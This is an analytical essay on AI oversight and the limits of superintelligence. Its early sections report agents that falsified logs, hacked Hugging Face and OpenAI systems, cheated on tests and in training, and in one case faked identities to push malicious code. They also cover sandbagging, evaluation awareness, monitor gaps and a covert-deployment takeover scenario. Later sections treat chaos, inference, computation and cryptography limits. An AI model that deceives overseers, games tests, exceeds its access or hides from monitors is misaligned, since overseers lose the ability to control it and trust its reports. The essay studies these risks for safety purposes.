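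Some agents did manage to falsify the record of their actions. Wijk and colleagues examined roughly 1,300 transcripts and found that at least 96, or about 7%, showed commands the agent hadn't run or results the commands hadn't produced. All the false entries they found were small, obvious tests. They found no agent that had used false entries to pass its task or had managed to erase earlier entries.

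OpenAI, by contrast, reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the 7%, because the transcripts with false entries came from OpenAI. The company may keep another record that the agents didn't reach, but Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not check this.

The agents rarely seemed interested in fooling people. In one of the clearest examples of deception, an agent tried to change Hugging Face's code and labelled the change as temporary diagnostics. But a search of all the transcripts found no agent that tried to tell a person what was going on, and between three and six that considered it. Among 1,200 human employees, somebody would very probably have reported a scheme like this. The agents stayed silent partly because they had no obvious way to raise an alarm.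 Copies of the same model also tend to make the same choice, so sharing a secret with more of them may hardly increase the risk of a leak.

### A failure to look, or a failure to see?

OpenAI's account suggests that its overseers mostly weren't watching the agents. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it has since introduced, which reads chains of thought, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also estimates that a second AI model, which it uses to review risky actions in its public products, would have flagged most of the agents' dangerous actions. OpenAI made these estimates afterward, knowing what the monitors had to find, but they are believable because the agents described their intentions so plainly.

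Faulty tasks also contributed. No model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those are probably impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent has more incentive to cheat when it can't succeed honestly, so better tests would remove some of that incentive.

When OpenAI went back over the models' training, it found that agents had been cheating there too, and that the training had sometimes rewarded them for it. One agent that had to recreate a program without seeing the original broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and earned full reward. Cheating of this kind became more common as training went on, and so did serious cases of agents sharing information without permission. The staff running the training hadn't noticed either trend. The argument that a superintelligence would out-plan its overseers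 depends on training being able to produce aims they would oppose. These findings are evidence that training can at least produce a habit they oppose without their knowledge, though a habit of cheating on tests is very different from a plan to take power.

Wijk and colleagues also saw only part of what happened. They had six days at OpenAI, and their remit covered only 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the activity in May and the takeover of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report. Within those limits, their data were fairly complete. They could identify the likely author of 99 out of 100 messages picked at random from the main board.

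Reading the data was harder because many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, although agents running on the same model had joined the attack. They did not catch it lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the exercise a "slop-vestigation", according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*. An early scan for deception missed all the false transcript entries. The investigators found them on their third visit with a scan specifically for tampering, though it still missed some.

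### A false identity and a real victim

Within a week of OpenAI's announcement, agents deceived a real person during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute gave the agents a cyber-security challenge, having deliberately given them internet access and turned off some safety filters. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents went beyond the test's intended scope in 10 of 122 runs, taking 19 such actions in total. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

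In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 looked up the maintainers of a real open-source project, invented online identities and pressed one maintainer to approve malicious code. When someone challenged the agent, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered coming back under another name. The maintainer rejected the code.

The activity lasted from 25 to 28 July, according to the institute's technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes in *Incident Report*. AISI had no system for monitoring the test as it ran. Cyber Daily reports that AISI's general monitoring picked up unusual network traffic on 28 July and that it began investigating within an hour. The agents' actions therefore went unnoticed for up to three days and were discovered through a side effect, the unusual traffic, much as the incident at OpenAI was discovered when Artifactory crashed.

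The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objects to describing such agents as "going rogue". In her view, the testers asked a system to hack and it hacked, and the phrase distracts from the people who gave it the tools and access. Her description fits much of what happened in both incidents, and the British testers had also set up some prompts wrongly. But some agents in the British tests exceeded their instructions even when they could have finished the task as intended, so impossible tasks can't be the whole explanation.

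Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that AI companies have multibillion-dollar incentives to prevent this behaviour and still can't. He adds that the science is too immature to show whether it is inevitable. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta have both disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing.

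### Could a covert deployment last?

After the investigation, Cotra wrote, speaking only for herself, that AI agents would probably be able to set up a lasting covert deployment inside an AI company within six months, or by about the end of February 2027. She doesn't claim that they will do so by then. She also describes how such a deployment could lead to a takeover. The hidden copies would compromise the systems meant to detect them and recruit newer models. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the copies would gain control over how it built later systems, and eventually over governments and armies that depended on those systems.

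Cotra's main evidence is how quickly the behaviour has grown. Six months earlier, a typical publicly known case involved a single agent that altered the tests for its own code. The July incident felt to her more than halfway from there to a full takeover. That distance can't be measured, so her comparison expresses alarm more than it predicts when a takeover might happen.

The agents' persistence supports her better. Agents near the end of their runs passed their research on to others with more time left. After OpenAI wiped the first message board, agents whose training had overlapped with it built another. On 19 July, agents using a different model came across secret keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. So shutting down one group of agents was not enough to undo what it had achieved.

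Still, all of these agents were running on computers that OpenAI had assigned to them, in a test it had started. When a large share of them, including the main organisers, stopped at once early on 12 July, the attack faded. A covert deployment would have to get its own computing power and keep it without anyone noticing that the chips were missing. Nobody has shown that present agents can do that for long.

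The agents' goals are another reason for doubt. They were trying to pass a test, and there is no sign that they were trying to keep running afterwards. Several gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments for the group, sometimes after other agents pressured them. They don't seem to have given much weight to their own survival, which is somewhat comforting, but a covert deployment would need the same willingness to make sacrifices for other copies.

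Some critics ask why OpenAI didn't run the test on machines with no network connection. That would have prevented this attack, and companies can do it for their most dangerous tests, but agents that do useful work usually need some access. Cotra calls relying on secure test environments alone a "losing battle", because in six months agents with the same motives will be much better at finding holes. OpenAI also found in early experiments that the instructions and software from its public products can make agents over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. But if companies run a hundred times as many agents, a hundredfold reduction leaves the expected number of attacks unchanged.

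Cotra's forecast for the first step is plausible, since the agents had already gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems. The later steps are much more speculative. Each gives people another chance to notice, and the July agents did little to avoid detection.

### Hidden ability

An AI that hides an ability just gives worse answers, so it may leave no trace like a crashed server or strange network traffic. Researchers study this behavior, called sandbagging, by building models that do it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) split into two teams. The red team prepared five models and trained some of them to underperform under certain conditions. The blue team had to work out which ones.

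*Auditing games for sandbagging*, the researchers' own summary, describes tests ranging from noughts and crosses to programming, graduate-level science questions and breaking into computers. The blue team saw each model's results and could compare it with a small model that it trusted, but couldn't compare the five with one another. In the first phase it put 160 hours of work into questioning the models, reading their answers and looking for signs of deception in their internal activity. Later it could also use methods that involve further training. AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* reports that the study covered ten methods. The blue team could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the others.

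This is hard because a weak model and a strong model that imitates it can get the same score with the same kinds of mistakes. But five models is a small sample. Tossing a coin for each would classify at least four correctly about 19% of the time, so a single game gives only a rough measure of how well a detection method works. The models also underperformed because people had trained them to, not because they had chosen to hide anything. A developer worried about its own model would have more information than the blue team did, because it could compare the model with earlier versions and see how its scores had changed during training. A superintelligence, though, might imitate a weaker system far better than anything the red team could build.

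To sandbag only when it matters, a model has to recognise when it is being tested. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. It would also let a model behave well only during tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of tasks when it doesn't recognise a test, and never when it does. If it recognises half of all tests, testers will see it misbehave in 5% of them. If it recognises 95%, they will see misbehaviour in 0.5%, a twentieth of the true rate. Evaluation awareness alone doesn't show that a model behaves differently outside tests, because an honest model may also notice that a task looks artificial. It also doesn't always improve behaviour. The agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that they were taking a test, and they cheated to pass it.

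### Only the failures are on record

Only concealment that failed gets into the record, just as studies of convicted burglars leave out the ones nobody caught. The published cases could look much the same whether people had detected one in ten attempts or nine in ten, so they are weak evidence that AI systems are poor at hiding.

Wijk and colleagues couldn't rule out that some false transcript entries had gone undetected, since sufficiently skilful tampering might leave no evidence. They thought this unlikely because there is a large gap between the crude tests they saw and tampering that removes all evidence of itself, and they would have expected to find some attempts in between. This argument is good when many agents of similar ability are improving a method step by step, but weaker when a system becomes much more capable from one model to the next, because the attempts in between might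 never happen.

How far the July agents' failures apply to a superintelligence depends on what gave them away. They were caught partly through clumsiness. A better planner wouldn't overload the server it was using to communicate, or write down its intentions where people could read them. Other evidence is harder to avoid, because anyone who breaks into another company's computers has to send data there, and the victim may keep records that the intruder can't reach. A superintelligence could reduce the risk of detection by acting less often, but it would then achieve less.

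The incidents give the weak claim some support, because they show that overseers can miss a great deal even when the systems are far from superintelligent. They don't support the strong claim, because OpenAI had most of the evidence it needed weeks before the attack, and a superintelligence might face overseers who had learned to use such evidence.

Overseers can sometimes estimate how many cases of deception they are missing by running two independent checks, a method ecologists use to count animals they can't all catch. Suppose one check finds 20 cases and another finds 15, with 10 in common. The second check caught half of the cases the first one found. If it catches half of all cases, there are about 30 in total. The two checks found 25 different cases, so about five escaped both. The estimate will be too low if some cases are much better hidden than others, because both checks will then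 find the same easy ones.

An auditing game avoids part of this problem, because the red team knows which models are hiding something and can count how many the blue team misses. A company could test its monitors the same way by planting deceptions in its own transcripts. But this test would measure only how well the monitors catch deceptions that people can think of with the tools they have now.

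## What a superintelligence could not predict or infer

An AI that invented a deception no person had ever thought of would still have to predict how people would react to it. In 1814, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined a mind that could calculate the whole future because it knew all the forces in nature and where everything was at one instant. People who expect a superintelligence to foresee every countermove are imagining something similar.

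A superintelligence would need perfect data to predict or infer everything. Intelligence can reduce but not remove two limits. Some systems magnify small errors so quickly that no measurement is precise enough for a long forecast, and some facts leave no trace in the data it has.

### Errors that grow

A system is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially. If a forecaster's first measurement is off by d, then after a time t the forecast is off by roughly

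error = d × e^(λt)

The number λ describes how fast errors grow in that system. Once the error reaches some size D, the forecast is useless. Solving for the time at which that happens gives

T = (1/λ) × ln(D/d)

The forecast horizon T grows only with the logarithm of the measurements' precision. If errors grow tenfold every day, measuring ten times more precisely extends the forecast by one day, and extending it by ten days requires measurements ten billion times more precise. A more intelligent forecaster can make better use of the measurements but can't change λ, the rate at which errors grow, because it is a property of the system.

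AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, analyzes a simplified pinball table. Three discs, each with a radius of 2 cm, stand in a triangle with 5 cm gaps between them. The ball moves without friction, and the player tries to keep it bouncing between the discs for as long as possible.

Suppose the shot is off to one side by a small distance d. The disc is curved, so the ball hits a part of it that faces a slightly different way, by an angle of at least d/R. Reflection doubles this, so the ball leaves in a direction that is off by at least 2d/R. By the time it has crossed the gap to the next disc, its path is off by at least

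L × 2d/R = 5 × 2d/2 = 5d

Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five. If the first shot is off by 10^−10 metres, about the width of an atom, 12 bounces multiply that by 5^12, or about 244 million. The ball is then 2.4 cm off course, so it may miss a disc it should have hit in the middle.

| Error in the first shot | Bounces until the ball is 2 cm off course |
|---|---|
| 0.1 mm | about 3 |
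| A thousandth of that | about 8 |
| The width of an atom | about 12 |
| A thousandth of an atom's width | about 16 |

Each thousandfold gain in precision makes about four more of a pinball's bounces predictable. AI Impacts puts the limit for any intelligence at 12 bounces, arguing that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle rules out aiming the ball more finely than an atom's width. This is too strict for an object as heavy as a pinball, for which the principle would allow a little over 20 bounces. But heat keeps the atoms on the surfaces of the ball and discs moving, so 12 may be about right in practice. A superintelligence with perfect equipment would predict somewhere between 12 and 25 bounces, while a person with a good camera might predict three.

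### Heninger and Johnson's argument

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that in a chaotic system, approximate knowledge of the present doesn't give even approximate knowledge of the distant future. This holds even if Laplace was right that exact knowledge of the present would give exact knowledge of the future, because our knowledge of the present is always approximate. Instruments have limited precision, computers round their numbers, and something outside the system may disturb it. Better engineering can reduce some of these errors, but heat and quantum effects will always leave some.

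Heninger and Johnson conclude that a superintelligence couldn't do much better than people at some tasks. People already play noughts and crosses almost perfectly, and nobody can predict the thirtieth bounce of a pinball at all. Chess is different, since programs now play far better than the best humans. Heninger and Johnson think that the tasks with little room for improvement include forecasting the weather more than about ten days ahead and predicting some of what human brains do.

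A good deal about chaotic systems remains predictable. Nobody can forecast the temperature in Paris on a particular day next July, but climate records give a good idea of the average. Even averages can be unreliable guides, though, if the pattern changes unpredictably or if the system can settle into several patterns depending on how it started.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) argues that chaos rules out some plans people imagine an AI making. In one kind of story, an AI confined to a computer makes a remark that slightly changes someone's tone of voice in their next conversation. This starts a chain of events that no person could follow and that ends with the AI having the factories it needs to kill everyone. No intelligence could plan this, because the outcome would depend on something chaotic somewhere along the chain.

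AI Impacts also doubts that an AI could control a person by simulating their brain and testing remarks on the simulation. Individual neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, so that small errors in predicting their activity grow substantially in less than a second. If the whole brain behaves like this, even the best possible copy would soon stop matching the original. The evidence about whole brains is weaker, because chaos is hard to distinguish from noise in recordings of brain activity. People are also clearly predictable in many ways.

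An AI can persuade people without simulating them. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, an AI changed opinions more than elite debaters did, relying on speed and a large number of factual claims. Chaos may prevent an AI from steering a particular person word by word, but it could still talk to a thousand people and find one who agrees to help.

### How to plan in a chaotic world

Critics reply that the same argument would rule out things people have already done. People can't predict chaotic systems either, yet they have travelled to the Moon and live through winters in Antarctica. Showing that a superintelligence could not far outdo people would require showing that people have already found nearly all the regularities in the world. That is hard to believe, because scientists keep finding more.

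A planner can often avoid the chaotic part of a problem. Professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and then shoot it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to them. They can't predict the bounces among the bumpers any better than a beginner can, but they win because they rarely need to. Similarly, an AI that wanted money could steal a password today instead of starting a rumour that might move the stock market next year. A planner can also prepare for every outcome, as people do when they put a roof on a house without knowing when it will rain.

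Feedback is even more powerful. Suppose a player could nudge the pinball between bounces, each time bringing it back to within 0.1 mm of the intended path. The error would grow to about 0.5 mm by the next disc, and the player would correct it again. This fairly clumsy player could control the ball indefinitely, while one who could only aim the first shot would lose control after 12 bounces, even with atomic precision. Chaos even helps the player who can make corrections, because a small push soon has a large effect. In some cases, control can remove the chaos. A double pendulum, one rod hanging from the end of another, normally swings chaotically, but fast enough vibration will hold it upright.

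Feedback is harder to use in secret because an AI has to keep watching and acting to correct its plan, and every correction gives its overseers another chance to notice. If they cut its connection, it can no longer make corrections and the plan goes off course. AI Impacts makes a similar point about the weather, which people can influence to some extent by seeding clouds, but only if they adjust what they do every day.

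Overseers can use feedback too. By repeatedly checking a system and restoring it to its proper state, they stop small disturbances from growing. They can also make some choices at random, such as by tossing a coin to decide which server to search.

Heninger and Johnson are therefore right that no superintelligence could foresee a long chain of particular events, which weakens the strong claim. Overseers who can make an AI commit to a plan and then lose contact with it have an advantage that its intelligence may not overcome. The critics are right that an AI could do great harm without such a plan, so the weak claim is hardly affected. AI Impacts largely agrees with the critics. It rejects Barak and Edelman's conclusion that people with narrow AI tools could compete effectively with a superintelligence, because people are bad at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable.

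### Room for improvement in weather forecasts

People could be close to this ceiling or far below it. The weather is a good test because forecasters have worked on it for decades with some of the world's largest computers. Heninger and Johnson note that short-range forecasts have improved at a steady rate. They guess that this took exponentially more computing power because the problem gets exponentially harder, as the formula for T would suggest. They estimated in 2023 that simulations do worse than historical averages after about ten days, while others put the limit at about two weeks.

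AI has since shown that forecasts could still improve before reaching that limit. In June 2025, Google DeepMind announced a partnership with the US National Hurricane Center and reported that its AI model could predict hurricanes' paths as accurately as a leading conventional model, but more than a day further ahead. A hurricane's strength is generally harder to predict than its path.

An extra day of warning makes a big difference to a city that has to evacuate. A much better forecaster would probably gain about that much on a chaotic system, which is far short of the perfect prediction Laplace imagined.

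### Room for improvement in forecasts about people

Overseers are people, so forecasts of politics and human behaviour matter more here than forecasts of storms. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), by the AI researcher Kaj Sotala, looks for the limit of such forecasting by studying the best human forecasters. In a tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, volunteers estimated the probability of events such as Greece leaving the European Union, and Tetlock called the most accurate volunteers "superforecasters".

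The tournament used Brier scores, where lower is better. On a yes-or-no question, the score is

2 × (1 − p)²

with p the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Always answering 50% gives 0.5, and perfect foresight gives 0. In the first year, superforecasters scored 0.25 and the other participants 0.37. By the end of the second year, the superforecasters had improved to 0.07, which is what someone would score by giving about 81% to the right answer every time.

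Superforecasters' predictions 300 days before an event were also more accurate than other people's 100 days before. If chaos had limited the ordinary forecasters, tripling their range would have taken enormously better data. Tripling T in the formula means cubing D/d, so someone whose first measurement was 100 times finer than the forecast had to be would need one a million times finer than the forecast. The superforecasters mostly read the same public news as everyone else, so the ordinary forecasters must have been far from the limit of what could be predicted.

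Sotala gives reasons to think that superforecasters, too, were below the limit of what can be predicted. When people imagine how a situation will develop, they can usually handle only about three causes and six steps, while computer models can handle thousands of variables. Superforecasters did better in teams, where members could investigate different parts of a question, and an AI could do the same with many copies of itself that share all their findings. Their forecasts also got worse when rounded to the nearest 5%, which suggests that the fine distinctions were informative.

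Even so, nobody could be expected to foresee some events. An early draft of *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who consider long-range political forecasting impossible. They ask what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. Nobody in 1870 could have predicted the sex of those eggs through political analysis, however thorough.

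But a planner can do well without foreseeing such shocks. The superforecasters showed no ability to predict events like the attacks of 11 September 2001, but after such an attack they can predict a good deal about its consequences, such as whether the United States would threaten Afghanistan's government. An AI that reacted to surprises faster and better than its overseers would gain an advantage from events neither had expected.

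#### AI catches up with the best human forecasters

By late 2026, AI systems were about as good as the best people at ordinary forecasting questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. The best of them, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the typical superforecaster on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events. These questions are often about one-off events, so they test judgement more than looking up a trend.

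Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it is comparing AI systems that keep improving with people who haven't had a chance to respond. Good Judgment is the superforecasters' organisation and has an interest in the result, but the objection is fair. The institute acknowledges the problem and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

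The forecasting site Metaculus avoids this problem by having people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The bot team trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026. The summer gap is so small that it could easily be chance, though four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. Adding weaker bots made the bot team much worse, and all 274 together trailed the professionals by 12 points.

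In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he thought they were close. Bots at the time held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus competition. He works with a company that makes one of those bots, but the rankings support his view.

#### Is the ceiling nearby?

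AI forecasters might have drawn level because they were improving and people happened to be in the way, or because nobody can do much better. A score can't settle which. Suppose that, given everything anyone could know, an event has a probability q. The best possible forecaster would answer q and get an average Brier score of

2q(1 − q)

If an event has a true probability q, the lowest Brier score that any forecaster, including a superintelligence, can expect is 2q(1 − q), counting the squared error on both outcomes. This is 0.5 for a coin toss and 0.18 for an event with a 90% chance. Nobody can observe q for an election or a war, so nobody can work out how much of a forecaster's error was avoidable.

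Market prices are harder to beat than individual people because they combine the judgement of everyone who bets. On ForecastBench, the forecasters see the market price before they answer. Dominus (2026) checked ForecastBench's 527 human and AI forecasters in August and found that none had reliably beaten that price, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. Most of those with enough results to test would have done better by copying the price.

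Still, forecasts can be more accurate than market prices. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that was less accurate than market prices on its own, but combining its forecasts with the prices gave better results than the prices alone. The prices must therefore have left out something the AI had noticed. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) reports a founder's claim that his AI turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. This doesn't contradict Dominus's result, since a trader can choose which questions to bet on. But it is weak evidence, because many people try to beat the markets and those who lose money are less likely to publicize it.

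The bots improved rapidly before spring 2026, which suggests that they had not yet reached a ceiling. They had not changed significantly by summer, but that is too short a time to show that they have reached one now. If they stay level with people for several years while improving at everything else, that would be good evidence of a low ceiling.

Planning requires conditional forecasts, such as how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that we don't yet know how well AI can make them. An AI deciding how to get past its overseers would need a conditional forecast for each thing it might do. It would carry out only one of these options, so it would never learn whether its forecasts for the others were right.

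People become expert at prediction mainly where they get quick, clear feedback. Sotala cites research that found expertise among weather forecasters, who learn the next day whether they were right, but little among intelligence analysts, who may never find out. An AI that had never attempted a takeover would be closer to the analyst's position. It could practise on simulated overseers, but the practice would be only as useful as the simulations were accurate.

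### Three frames of a falling apple

Chaos limits what a mind can predict from the data it has. People also disagree about how much a superintelligence could infer from very little data. Eliezer Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (2008) is the best-known argument that it could infer a lot.

The story is set in a world where the average person is as clever as today's top fraction of a per cent and potential Einsteins are common. One night the stars start to flicker, one per second, each becoming either 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer. After about seven weeks, people have received some four million bits, or half a megabyte. They realise that the bits form a picture, and years of work suggest that it shows objects in five-dimensional space. A second picture arrives ten years later, and a third ten years after that. By the fifth, people know the other world's physics so well that the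 picture looks almost exactly as they predicted.

People play the part of an AI in a box, and the senders, who are slow and not very bright, are their overseers. The people hide how clever they are, persuade the senders to give them internet access, and take over some of the senders' computers. Then they get someone to mix chemicals that build tiny machines. For the senders, the whole conversation lasts only three days, and they never suspect anything.

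Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein made very poor use of the evidence he had. He suggests that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame. He accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from data, but says it is far above anything people have achieved.

titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, examined the apple claim in detail. A clever enough mind might learn from the first few frames that the world contains solid objects in three dimensions and that the apple speeds up as it falls. After that, each frame adds less. By the two-thousandth, there is almost nothing left to learn from watching an apple fall, however sharp the picture.

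Even Newton's theory, in which all masses attract each other, would be hard to infer from watching apples fall. Two apples falling side by side don't visibly move towards each other. By Newton's law, 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each drift about a billionth of a metre towards the other in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller because of an arithmetic error.) A gentle breeze pushes on the apples with billions of times more force than their attraction to each other.

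Many other theories fit the same pictures. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or the camera might be in a spaceship that is speeding up. To prefer Newton's theory, the viewer would have to suppose that an object outside the picture is about 10^25 times as heavy as anything in it. The Earth is that object, but this would seem a strange guess to a viewer who had never heard of it.

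titotal then reveals that the two pictures in the essay, an apple and some grass, came from computer graphics. The software that made them didn't include general relativity, or even Newton's theory of gravity. A mind that confidently deduced either from those pictures would have been wrong about the world they came from.

The two writers disagree less than it seems. Yudkowsky claims only that a superintelligence would have general relativity among the theories it was considering, perhaps behind Newton's. titotal attacks the stronger claim that it would have good reason to believe general relativity. A superintelligence could very likely write down the equations, since mathematicians had developed the geometry before Einstein needed it, but it couldn't tell from three frames of video whether they were true.

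### Why intelligence can't replace evidence

Bayes' rule shows why. When someone compares two theories, A and B,

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if A is true / probability of the evidence if B is true)

Suppose a superintelligence gives simpler theories more weight, as AIXI does, and the shortest program for general relativity is 20 bits longer than the one for Newton's theory. It starts with odds of 2^20, or about a million to one, in favour of Newton. For a video of a falling apple, both theories predict the same pixels in every frame, so the video gives no evidence for either theory over the other. The odds will be the same after a million frames, no matter how long the superintelligence thinks about them.

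Suppose a superintelligence starts with odds of a million to one against general relativity, then sees measurements showing that Mercury's orbit turns by about a hundredth of a degree per century more than Newton's theory predicts. General relativity predicts the extra turn. If the measurements are a billion times more probable under general relativity than under Newton's theory, the odds become a thousand to one in favour of general relativity. A superintelligence could need only this one fact where people needed decades of argument, but it would still need someone to have observed Mercury through a telescope.

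A superintelligence could choose between theories with less evidence than people need. It could think of theories that others missed, work out exactly what each predicts, notice a faint pattern in data that others discarded, and design the experiment that best separates the remaining theories. But it could not tell apart two theories that predict the same observations.

Yudkowsky describes the limit the same way. He notes that one more bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, and that we can't learn anything about a quantity from data uncorrelated with it. His characters also rely on more than thought to succeed. They wait decades for more pictures, and later read the senders' physics papers and use their laboratories.

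Real AI systems have far more data than the three pictures in the story. Developers train them on a large part of everything people have written, including the results of centuries of experiments, and titotal accepts that no real AI would be so short of data. In science, a superintelligence might therefore find a great deal in existing data that people have overlooked, and then need new experiments to go further. How long those experiments took would depend on physical limits as well as intelligence.

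A superintelligence could probably use its overseers' writing style, working hours and past decisions to infer much more about them than they would expect. The timing of replies might reveal how many people are on duty, and small changes in its tasks might reveal that a new test is coming. A safeguard may therefore not stay secret just because overseers avoid mentioning it.

A superintelligent AI could not infer a password chosen by throwing dice if nobody had typed it anywhere the AI could see. Every possible password would fit the AI's observations equally well, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule would be 1 for any two of them. The AI would have to observe the password, trick someone into revealing it, or get in without it.

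## What a superintelligence could not compute or build

A superintelligence couldn't infer a password that someone chose by throwing dice, but with enough computing power it could try every possibility. Physics limits how many it could try. Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit on any superintelligence: ignorance (including imprecise measurements and the limits on prediction), fundamental physics, complexity theory, logic, the pace of the physical world, and the difficulty of rearranging matter.

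### The energy needed to try every key

By Landauer's principle, a computer that erases one bit of information gives off at least this much heat:

E = kT ln 2

Erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. At room temperature, this minimum is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. A bit that might be 0 or 1 has two possible states, and erasing it leaves one. Under the second law of thermodynamics, total disorder can't fall, so the disorder the bit loses has to reappear as heat.

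Suppose an AI tries every value of an encryption key, and moving from one value to the next erases just one bit.

| Key length | Possible keys | Minimum energy | Roughly equal to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 2 × 10^19 | 0.05 joules | Lifting a 5-gram coin one metre |
| 128 bits | 3 × 10^38 | 10^18 joules | 1% of the electricity the world uses in a year |
| 192 bits | 6 × 10^57 | 2 × 10^37 joules | 1,500 years of the Sun's output |
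| 256 bits | 10^77 | 3 × 10^56 joules | The lifetime output of nearly three trillion Suns |

Cooling the computer to 3.2 kelvin, close to the temperature of empty space, would reduce the last figure to about 30 billion Suns. Landauer's bound doesn't rule out trying every 128-bit key, although real chips would use far more energy than the minimum.

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier made this argument about long keys in his textbook *Applied Cryptography*. On a cryptography mailing list, a contributor who signed as Ian objected that reversible computing could use less energy. A reversible computer keeps enough information to run every step backwards, so it erases nothing and Landauer's bound doesn't apply to it. The objection is correct, but Bremermann's limit, also on DeepMind's list, still caps any computer at about 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second for each kilogram of its mass. An ideal one-kilogram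 computer would need about two billion times the age of the universe to try every 256-bit key. To finish in ten years, a computer would need the mass of an asteroid about 120 kilometres across.

For most purposes, these limits are too distant to matter. An H100 chip with its cooling uses about 1.3 × 10^−12 joules per operation, more than 400 million times the minimum energy for erasing one bit. An operation handles many bits, so the true gap is smaller, but chips could still become far more efficient. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that shortages of power, cooling, networking and data centres may hold AI back well before fundamental physics does. In one of its scenarios, the world has twice the computing capacity AGI needs when AGI arrives, and a shortage then slows the step to superintelligence. If the world has only three-quarters of the capacity AGI needs,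 the shortage delays AGI too. These capacity figures are illustrative assumptions, not estimates.

The speed of light limits a fast mind more than a slow one. A signal needs at least 37 milliseconds to travel from London to New York and back. To an AI that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person, that would seem like 37 seconds, so its parts on different continents could not work together as closely as parts in one building. The delay hardly helps human overseers, because a person needs several times those 37 milliseconds to press a button.

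### A cleverer method

The energy calculation rules out brute force, meaning trying every key, but a codebreaker may not need to do that. Many websites protect their traffic with RSA, which anyone can break by finding the two prime factors of a very large number. For a 2,048-bit number, trying every possible factor would take up to 2^1024 attempts, far more than the 256-bit search. But better mathematics has reduced the work without any change in physics. The best known method for ordinary computers takes only about 2^112 steps, and a large enough quantum computer would need only billions.

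AI has started to find such improvements. Cryptographers designed lattice-based codes to withstand quantum computers. A lattice is a regular grid of points, and finding the grid point closest to a given position is very hard in hundreds of dimensions. In November 2026, an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude found a new quantum attack on some such problems. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that the attack weakens the mathematics behind two encryption standards only slightly, and that Anthropic sees no real-world risk to today's security. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside experts, also found that the attack doesn't break the standards but expects it to improve.

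The same model also proved results that support the security of some lattice systems. A more capable mathematician can therefore find reasons to trust a code as well as ways to break it. But until someone proves that no fast attack on a code exists, overseers who rely on it risk the AI finding one.

### Problems that are easy to check and hard to solve

Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. Whether P equals NP is a famous open question in computer science.

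In the blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Anyone can check a proposed group by looking at 44,850 pairs. But three billion users can form about 10^2,229 groups of 300, and nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying them all. Tens of thousands of other problems, including finding the shortest route through a list of cities, are equivalent to this one, in the sense that a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all.

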